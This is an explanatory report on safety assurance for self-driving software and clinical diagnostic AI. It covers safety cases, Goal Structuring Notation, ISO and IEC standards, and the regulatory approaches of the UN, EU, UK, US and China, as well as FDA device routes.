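# Safety and reliability assurance for self-driving software and clinical diagnostic AI

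## What is a safety case, and why is learned software hard to fit into one?

Safety assurance is the engineering discipline of showing that a system is safe enough to use, both before and throughout its use. Engineers developed it for reactors, railways and aircraft. It is now also needed for software that drives cars and software that reads scans or patient records to flag disease or recommend treatment. Both can injure people when they are wrong, and both contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers of driving systems, and to a lesser extent the makers and buyers of clinical software, use a document called a safety case to argue that the products are safe enough. Safety cases were developed before modern machine learning and don't fit it well.

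### Two kinds of software

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of five stages. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software identifies objects and drivable road, and estimates each object's position and speed. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a path for the car, and control software turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Because engineers can inspect what passes between stages, they can investigate whether a crash began when perception missed a pedestrian or when planning chose a bad path around one that had been detected.

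Many developers are now removing some of those joints. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the robotaxi operator's move from many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to a few large ones. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further and are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

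A clinical tool usually has a shorter chain of steps. It computes a score from an X-ray, a heart trace or a set of laboratory results, and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. A clinician then decides what to do. Because the software doesn't act on the patient directly, it causes harm through people's decisions. For example, a doctor might trust a clean result and send home a patient with a tumour, or a surgeon might take a biopsy from someone healthy.

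Both sectors use much the same vocabulary for such harms. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the international standard for device makers, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A missed pedestrian and a missed tumour are both hazards. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk control is a measure that prevents the hazard or limits the harm, such as an emergency brake that works independently of the main software, or a second doctor who reads every scan.

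Estimating a system's risk requires knowing where it will be used and on whom. For a driving system, this is set out in its operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. New United Nations rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within such a domain (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The equivalent for a medical device is its intended use, which ISO ties to the manufacturer's specifications and instructions. It typically names the medical condition, patients, part of the body, users and setting. Both terms limit what the evidence can support, so results from dry suburban streets can't support a claim that a car is safe in snow, and results from adults can't support a claim that a diagnostic tool works for children.

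### The safety case and its origins

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition is close to the UK Ministry of Defence's, which *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) uses in its review of six British industries.

That definition depends on what "acceptably" means. The British industries in the review hold that an operator must keep reducing risk until the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. The ISO standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. So every step of a safety case can be sound even if other people would reject its threshold for acceptable risk.

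The nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. A fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and required a safety case. Regulations for Britain's railways followed in 1994, at the time of privatisation, and in 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

Sujan and colleagues see a broader shift in British regulation behind these changes. Regulators once told firms which technical rules to follow, but increasingly they set goals and left firms to show that they had met them. This suits new technology because nobody has to write detailed rules for a machine that does not exist yet, though critics object that firms can turn the process into a paperwork exercise. Healthcare was late to make this shift. In 2016 the review found only one British health authority that required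 safety cases, the one responsible for health informatics in the National Health Service. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its rules on driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as central to them.

### One small argument, drawn out

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, and gaps in the argument are hard to spot in prose. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York therefore devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing the argument as a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the rules. Claims, which the standard calls goals, go in rectangles, and evidence goes in circles. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain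 how smaller claims support a bigger one. Context limits the scope of a claim, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads point to context. No claim may support itself, even indirectly.

Here is an invented argument about software that detects stop signs:

- Top claim: the stop-sign detector does not expose road users to unreasonable risk.
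- Context: the car drives only on mapped town streets, in daylight, at up to 30 mph.
- Strategy: argue that the detector finds the signs, and that the car stops even when it does not.
- Sub-claim: the detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to brake.
  - Evidence: test results on photographs of signs from these streets, none of them used in training.
- Sub-claim: if the detector misses a sign, the car still stops, because its map marks the junction.
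  - Evidence: logs from a test track where engineers covered the signs.
- Assumption: the map shows every stop sign in the area.

The assumption fails when a road crew puts up a temporary sign, which is also when the car most needs the detector. The argument also does not cover the opposite mistake, in which the car brakes hard for a sign that faces a side street. Both sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false. SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. GSN makes the reasoning easier to follow and to challenge.

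### What learned software lacks

For conventional software, much of the evidence at the bottom of such a diagram comes from checking code against a written specification. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers start from hazards, derive safety goals, refine those into requirements and then into code, and verify each step against the one before. A reader of the finished safety case can trace a piece of software back to the hazard it guards against.

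Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, conclude that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian" and that people also need examples. Developers turn to training because they can't write a complete specification for these categories, and the usual safety evidence is missing for the same reason.

The mathematics makes the gap plain. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out the standard picture of supervised learning. A developer has n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ (an image, say) with a label yᵢ ("pedestrian"). Some unknown function f produced the labels. Training searches for a function h that approximates f, by adjusting the model's parameters to shrink a measure of error called the loss. In a common form, the loss is an average over the examples:

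L = (1/n) × Σ error(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum covers only the n training examples, so a low L does not by itself guarantee that h is close to f on any other image. The number of possible images is enormous, since one frame of high-definition video contains more than six million numbers. Unlike a specification, which can cover infinitely many cases in a sentence, a training set contains only finitely many. Salay and Czarnecki add that it may under-represent dangerous situations, because those tend to be rare. The model may also rely on incidental details of the training data, and conditions after release may come to differ from that data.

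Nor can a reviewer read a neural network line by line. Its behaviour sits in a mass of numerical weights that mean little to a human reader, so code inspections and walkthroughs have almost nothing to work on. To put a figure on the damage, Salay and Czarnecki went through the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. If the software is readable but has no specification, 50 per cent of verification methods and 52 per cent of testing methods still apply. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret it, 97 per cent of the testing methods survive but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. They varied one condition at a time. A network that detects pedestrians typically has both problems at once, so it should keep at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. (This is a count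 of methods in one standard, made before standards bodies wrote guidance for machine learning. It does not measure how dangerous the software is.)

Learned software also encounters inputs that nobody listed. Traditional hazard analysis focuses heavily on parts that can break, but a learned component can cause harm while working exactly as built, because it cannot cope with the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions automated cars on American streets that got stuck in fresh concrete and others that failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. It describes road situations as an open-ended "long tail", in which each odd event is rare but new ones keep occurring.

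Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the complaint in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They argue that classical safety cases presuppose precise specifications and known failure modes, whereas AI developers discover what a system can do only after training it. They are mainly concerned with generative AI, whose behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt, and not all of their argument applies to other AI. A tumour detector with fixed weights, for example, does one narrow job and normally gives the same score each time it receives the same image. But its developers also learn much of what they know about its failures by testing it.

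One response is to surround the learned part with something that engineers can specify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that produces explicit objects and road layouts alongside its internal learned signals, and a separate layer on the car that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, which engineers can write down. This helps, but Waymo also calls the checking layer "AI-based", so some of the specification problem may reappear there. The checker also cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from the data it receives. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends, since they favour a company with years of testing, and treats the contest with end-to-end designs as unsettled. Another response is to rebuild the safety argument around the data, as in AMLAS, a six-stage method for learned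 components from the University of York.

### Accuracy, and why it is not safety

Developers have no specification to check learned software against, so they count its errors instead. A false positive is an alarm when there is no real case, and a false negative is a real case that the software misses. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged.

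Neither figure answers the question that a worried patient asks, which is whether a flag means illness. That is the positive predictive value, the probability that a positive result is correct. The negative predictive value is the same thing for an all-clear. Both depend on how common the condition is. If p is the share of people who have it, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

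Take an invented tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, and run it on 10,000 people in two places.

| | Screening programme (1 in 100 ill) | Specialist clinic (1 in 5 ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 200 |
| Healthy and flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Healthy and cleared | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 82% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 97.4% |

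Most of the software's flags are right in the clinic, but when the same software is used in the screening programme, more than five out of six are false alarms. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is misleading here because the tool scores about 95 per cent in the screening programme, while a program that cleared everybody without examining anyone would score 99 per cent.

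Even a well-chosen error rate doesn't measure the consequences of each error. Suppose a car's software misreads one speed-limit sign in every hundred. If it reads a 60 mph sign as 30, the car drives too slowly, which is a nuisance and sometimes a danger to the traffic behind. If it reads a 30 mph sign as 60, the car may pass a row of houses at twice the limit. The error rate is one per cent in both cases. For this reason, Paterson and colleagues, who list this confusion among the possible failures of a sign detector, insist that a claim about safety is different from a claim about performance. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the related point that the detection scores developers optimise in perception software may be only weakly related to planning. Improving those scores may therefore not improve the driving.

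Suppose a clinical tool misses five of every hundred brain bleeds on head scans. One hospital uses it to reorder the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan, so a missed bleed means a longer wait, which can be serious. Another hospital uses it to clear scans that no radiologist will then read, so patients with missed bleeds may be sent home. The tool's sensitivity is 95 per cent in both hospitals, but a safety case written for the first use would not support the second.

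## Which standards and laws apply to self-driving software?

Engineers who build a safety case for a self-driving car draw mainly on five standards. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software that malfunction, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but still cause harm, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine-learned components. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the automated driving system as a whole, and UL 4600 lists what the safety case must address. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. Countries' laws differ on whether someone outside the company must examine the safety case before the car goes into service.

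### ISO 26262: faults

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor that short-circuits or a coding error that disables the brakes. Engineers take each possible malfunction in a particular driving situation and give it three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
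- Exposure runs from E1, for situations the car very rarely meets, to E4, for those that take up more than a tenth of its driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1 to C3. C1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90 per cent, and C3 fewer than that.

The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same answer. A total of 10 means Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest level, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The level determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the part concerned.

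Suppose a fault weakens a car's brakes in town traffic. Someone could die, so the fault rates S3, and the car spends much of its time in town traffic, so it also rates E4. If almost any driver would press the pedal harder and stop in time, it rates C1, and the total of eight gives level B. In a driverless car, nobody can press harder, and a pedestrian may have no time to jump clear, so the rating becomes C3 and the same fault needs level D. The driver provides much of the risk reduction in an ordinary car, and a driverless car has to replace it with engineering.

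Learned components make the higher levels of ISO 26262 hard to reach, partly because many of the standard's verification methods depend on a specification or readable code. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes a further problem with test coverage. The standard calls for measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, because untested code may hide unwanted behaviour. But a neural network runs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one randomly chosen image can exercise most of the code and reveal almost nothing. Thomas and Conrad estimate that a learned component on its own might reach only the quality-management level or a little above. A system that needs a higher level must add other safeguards, such as a conventional program that checks the component's output.

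### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies. Its central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the design. Low sun might wash out a camera image, for example, and hide a pedestrian although the camera and the software are both in working order. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
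|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers have examined the scenario and the car copes | Area 2: engineers know that the car may cause harm |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has examined the scenario, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has examined the scenario, and the car may cause harm |

Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the design or by narrowing the operational design domain, for example by keeping the car off the road when the sun is low. To shrink area 3, they first have to find the scenarios in it through simulation, track tests and supervised driving. Each scenario they discover moves into area 2, where they can work on it. Some self-driving cars have driven into fresh concrete, which was probably an area 3 scenario.

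Nobody can count the scenarios that remain in area 3, so the standard requires the developer to set its own acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and argue that the system meets it. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) cites one of the standard's examples, a maximum number of incidents per hour, and adds that what counts as "unreasonable" depends on the organisation's appetite for risk.

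### ISO/PAS 8800: learned components

Neither of those standards explains in detail how to write safety requirements for training data or decide whether a trained model is good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 to fill that gap. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies the specification to a stop-sign detector for British roads.

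The example starts with the vehicle. A conventional safety analysis fixes how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. Engineers then consider how fast the car may be going, how well it brakes on a bad surface and how many video frames it needs before it reacts. This yields three requirements for the detector:

- It must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
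- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99 per cent of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers can't easily train a network against a distance in metres, so they translate these requirements into a machine-learning score. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more signs, makes fewer false detections and places its boxes more accurately. The score must be at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

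The requirements for the data follow from those for the model. The images must resemble those the car's own camera will record, show signs used on British roads, and include every feasible combination of the listed conditions. The example begins with about 52,000 photographs of 43 sign types from German roads. The team removes signs that Britain does not use, merges some rare wildlife warnings into one class, discards surplus speed limit signs, and adds synthetic rain, fog and glare. People not involved in development assemble a separate set of images for the final checks, with extra examples of combinations that human drivers find hard. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the testers' scale.

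This restores some of the traceability that learned software lacks, since an assessor can follow a chain from the missed stop sign to the photographs. However, a detector that finds nineteen of twenty signs in every frame where they appear, and never finds the twentieth, could also score 95 per cent of frames. Misses tend to cluster, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, so a developer has to count missed signs as well as missed frames. The data requirement is also demanding. The listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations, and multiplying those by 43 sign types gives about 74,000 cases, more than the number of photographs. Many combinations will be impossible, but the developer has to justify leaving them out, and synthetic images will have to supply many of the rest.

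### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600: the whole system

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, applies to Level 3 and 4 automation. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but may ask a human to take over, while a Level 4 system must reach safety without help. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* describes the scope as guidance on safe design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment, with some attention to cybersecurity. The document exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it came out, which would include the robotaxis then carrying passengers.

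UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It is the only one of the five built entirely around the safety case. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but mainly as a compilation of the documents that its own process generates. UL 4600 is more like a long list of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan summarize as "Have you considered this?" The prompts cover hazards, learned functions, people inside and outside the vehicle, maintenance, data links, software tools and the effects of later changes. A developer may argue that a prompt does not apply but can't skip it without explanation. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for measurements after launch to detect when a claim in the safety case may be false, but it does not specify how well the car has to drive.

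### Who can require a safety case

Some governments inspect the evidence before a vehicle goes into service, and others step in when something goes wrong.

| Place | Official approval before deployment? | Who assesses safety |
|---|---|---|
| Countries applying the new UN regulation | Yes | A national type-approval authority |
| European Union, under its 2022 rules | Yes | A national type-approval authority or its technical service |
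| Great Britain, under the 2024 Act | Yes | The transport secretary, through government agencies |
| United States, federal level | No | The manufacturer first, then the federal regulator if it suspects a defect |
| California | Yes, by permit | The Department of Motor Vehicles and, for passenger services, the Public Utilities Commission |
| China | Yes | The industry ministry, which admits vehicle types to the market |

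The UN rules of June 2026 come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and, according to Inside Global Tech, is only a template that each country may choose to adopt. UN officials expect the framework to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, vehicles from one member country can then be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement.

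Both versions require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers also need a safety management system for the whole life of the product, and UN News (2026) reports that this system must be audited. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the broad rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and finds no quantitative performance requirements. This was deliberate, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

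Officials were still working out how to apply the rules in the autumn of 2026. According to a British paper from September listed on GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements had no matching assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions had no matching requirements. In October, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, since investigators may struggle to reproduce the systems' decisions or find the cause of a crash.

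The European Union's own rules contain more numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative limit, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. For particular manoeuvres the regulation is much more exact. Below 60 km/h, for example, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in ahead, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least:

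v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle and β is its maximum deceleration, normally 6 m/s². The car has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking, and its brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. The first term is the distance the car needs to lose its extra speed, v²/(2β), divided by v to give a time. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Manufacturers may depart from the listed parameters if they document why the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

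The approval authority uses spot checks and tests to verify the manufacturer's argument and confirm that the company follows the processes it describes. The EU also caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, which limits how many vehicles a mistake could affect. A draft amendment on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, would lift that cap first for cars that park themselves.

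In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the transport secretary responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must judge this against a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives. The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations, and in 2025 the government set a target of fully implementing the Act in the second half of 2027.

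Under US federal law, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then investigate suspected defects and order recalls. Sidley points out that these standards leave little room for a safety case because federal law requires them to be specific and objective. The United States voted for the UN template, but the vote does not change domestic law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that decides it cannot adopt such a template must notify the UN forum in writing and give its reason.

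NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year. Its rulemaking has tended towards lighter regulation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), another law firm's review, describes a January request for comments on safety standards that may no longer serve a meaningful purpose. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

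Such a law could displace rules like California's. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and it can suspend any of them. Robotaxi companies need further permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Companies therefore need approval before they operate, but the state leaves much of the safety judgement to them. Under deployment rules that date from 2018, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain and certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe.

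China has taken the UN text and added detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types with Level 3 or 4 systems from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the ministry planned more detailed technical requirements than the UN's and better user training to prevent misuse. 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), published on the state portal China.org.cn, adds that the standard introduces standardised test scenarios.

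### Is a process without a pass mark enough?

Most of these standards and laws govern how a company works and what it documents. They rarely specify how safe the finished car must be. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected to this in its comments to NHTSA on the UN draft. It accepts the careful human driver as a general concept but considers it insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and regulators can check. It also warns that without independent evaluation, American companies' safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

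Defenders of the UN approach can reply that nobody has agreed on the number. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which a manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a human driver, a set of expected behaviours, or both. No approach is presumed better, and the manufacturer should explain its choice. Researchers on driverless trains have the same difficulty. Thomas and Conrad report that one simple estimate gives train drivers an error rate of one per thousand hours, which would set a demanding target for a machine. Other research found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, which suggests a much lower target.

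Even with an agreed limit, developers would still have to prove that their systems meet it. At the EU's indicative limit, a system would cause one death on average every ten million hours, and 1,000 cars driving nonstop would need nearly fourteen months to complete that many. No developer can gather that evidence before launch without running a large fleet. Wagner and Carlan therefore propose basing the decision to deploy on validation, rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture and feedback from the road, then checking the predictions as experience accumulates. They reject the idea that a company may launch with low standards because later updates will fix the bugs. Their employer, Edge Case Research, has an interest here because it helps developers build safety cases.

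The reply is persuasive against a single figure for the whole car, but much less so against pass marks for particular abilities. The EU already has such pass marks for pedestrians and for vehicles cutting in, and Hawkins derives them for a stop sign. The public seems to want more of them. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79 per cent of American adults supported a "vision test" of whether automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such tests could catch a plainly inadequate system whatever the manufacturer claimed in its safety case. But they cover only situations that somebody thought to write down, so a regulator still depends on the manufacturer's argument and the reviewer's skill for area 3 of the ISO 21448 grid.

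## Which standards and laws apply to clinical AI?

Makers of clinical software mainly follow two engineering standards. ISO 14971 covers how a manufacturer manages the risks of a medical device, and IEC 62304 covers how it develops and maintains the software. Neither requires a safety case. American and EU device laws don't generally require one either, although an outside reviewer usually examines the evidence before a higher-risk device goes on sale. England's health service requires two safety cases, one from the manufacturer and one from the hospital that installs the software.

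### ISO 14971: managing risk

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer first writes a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. Its engineers describe the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, and estimate the risk from each. If a risk doesn't meet the criteria, they add controls, verify that the controls work, and check whether they create new risks. The manufacturer then evaluates the device's overall remaining risk. After launch, it must keep collecting information and revise the analysis if the device turns out worse than expected.

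All of this goes into a risk management file, which must let a reader trace every hazard to its controls and the evidence that they work. The file contains most of the elements of a safety case, but the standard doesn't require an explicit argument connecting them.

Guidance on the standard splits the probability of harm into two parts:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that the situation leads to harm. Suppose a hospital uses software to clear 20,000 head scans a year. Two per cent of the scans show a bleed, and the software misses one bleed in twenty, so P₁ is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. If one missed bleed in ten causes serious harm, the probability of harm, P = P₁ × P₂, is one in 10,000, or about two patients a year. If a radiologist also reads every scan and catches nine in ten of the bleeds the software missed, the expected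 harm falls to one patient every five years. That figure holds only if the radiologist reads a scan just as carefully after the software has cleared it.

The standard also ranks risk controls. Manufacturers must first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. A line in the manual telling doctors to check every result is therefore the weakest kind of control.

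ISO 14971 was written for all kinds of medical devices and contains little about training data. British and American standards bodies filled some of that gap in 2023 with a guide published as BS/AAMI 34971 and AAMI TIR34971. It follows the steps of ISO 14971 without adding requirements, and describes what can go wrong with machine learning at each one, such as unrepresentative data, wrong labels, users who trust the output too much, and software that keeps learning after release.

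### IEC 62304: developing the software

IEC 62304, which dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015, sorts software into three safety classes by the harm it could contribute to. Engineers must assume that the software will fail, because nobody can estimate the probability of a coding error with any confidence. They may then consider safeguards outside the software, including clinical procedures. The software is in class A if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it is in class B if the possible injury is not serious and class C if it could be serious or fatal.

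Manufacturers of software in any class must produce a development plan, written requirements, records of system tests and a maintenance plan. They must also control versions and investigate reported problems. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on each software unit, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. The head-scan software would probably be in class C if it cleared scans alone. If a radiologist also read every scan, the manufacturer might argue for a lower class, which requires less documentation, but that argument relies heavily on the radiologist to catch the software's errors.

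This scheme does not suit learned components well, because documents about their code reveal little about their behaviour. The amended standard has no requirements for choosing training data or deciding when a model is good enough, a gap that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses for cars. It does have rules for "software of unknown provenance", meaning components that the manufacturer did not develop under the standard. The manufacturer must specify what each component has to do and review its known faults. This is manageable for a code library, but much harder for a large language model that another company runs and updates.

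### Routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk into Class I (lowest), II or III (highest). Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the evidence must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

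This spares manufacturers from proving again what FDA already accepts, but it tests each product only relative to an earlier one. If five successive products were each compared with the one before, and each lost one percentage point of sensitivity, a modest study could easily miss each drop. Yet sensitivity would fall from 95 per cent in the original predicate to 90 per cent in the fifth product.

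A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, in which FDA reviews the device on its own evidence and creates a new classification for it. FDA usually adds "special controls", such as particular kinds of testing. Later devices of the same type can use the first as a predicate, but they must also meet these controls. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, took this route in 2018, and Paige Prostate, which helps pathologists find prostate cancer, did so in 2021. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which normally involves clinical studies.

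Some decision support falls outside device law altogether. Under a 2016 statute, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
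- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them.

A program that reads X-rays is therefore a device even if a doctor carefully checks its output, and so is one that gives a diagnosis directly to patients. A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with published guidelines can be exempt. The fourth condition is hard for machine-learning software to meet, because a doctor can't easily review the basis for a score computed from millions of weights.

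FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, highlights two of the update's considerations: whether the software supports or replaces professional judgement, and whether the professional can check the software's reasoning. FDA also no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that offers one recommendation rather than a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

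### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI is harder to fit into these routes because users can ask a chatbot almost any question, and it may answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper seeking advice on the problem. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

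Sources disagree on whether any such device is already on sale. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after the paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025 with a language-model function under clinicians' supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. The two sources may disagree only on whether such a layer counts as regulated use of generative AI.

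The paper rates each function of a device on two axes: its independence and the consequence of relying on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides independence into four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing a person towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Consequences range from limited to severe. Innolitics gives some of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care carries a lot, although both are only information. Likewise, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat rates below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

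Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, compares the axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971. The comparison works for severity but only partly for probability, because independence affects whether anyone catches an error before it reaches the patient, not how often the software makes one. A very reliable autonomous tool could be safer than an unreliable advisory tool whose users rarely check it.

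The FDA also suggests testing these devices somewhat as doctors are tested. Testers can't try a chatbot on every possible conversation, just as examiners can't test a trainee on every patient they might meet. The first stage would be benchmarking, which means putting the finished product, not just the language model inside it, through large sets of standard tests. Innolitics lists ten proposed elements, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing consistently across groups of patients. A device could fail by missing an emergency or by sending everyone to hospital.

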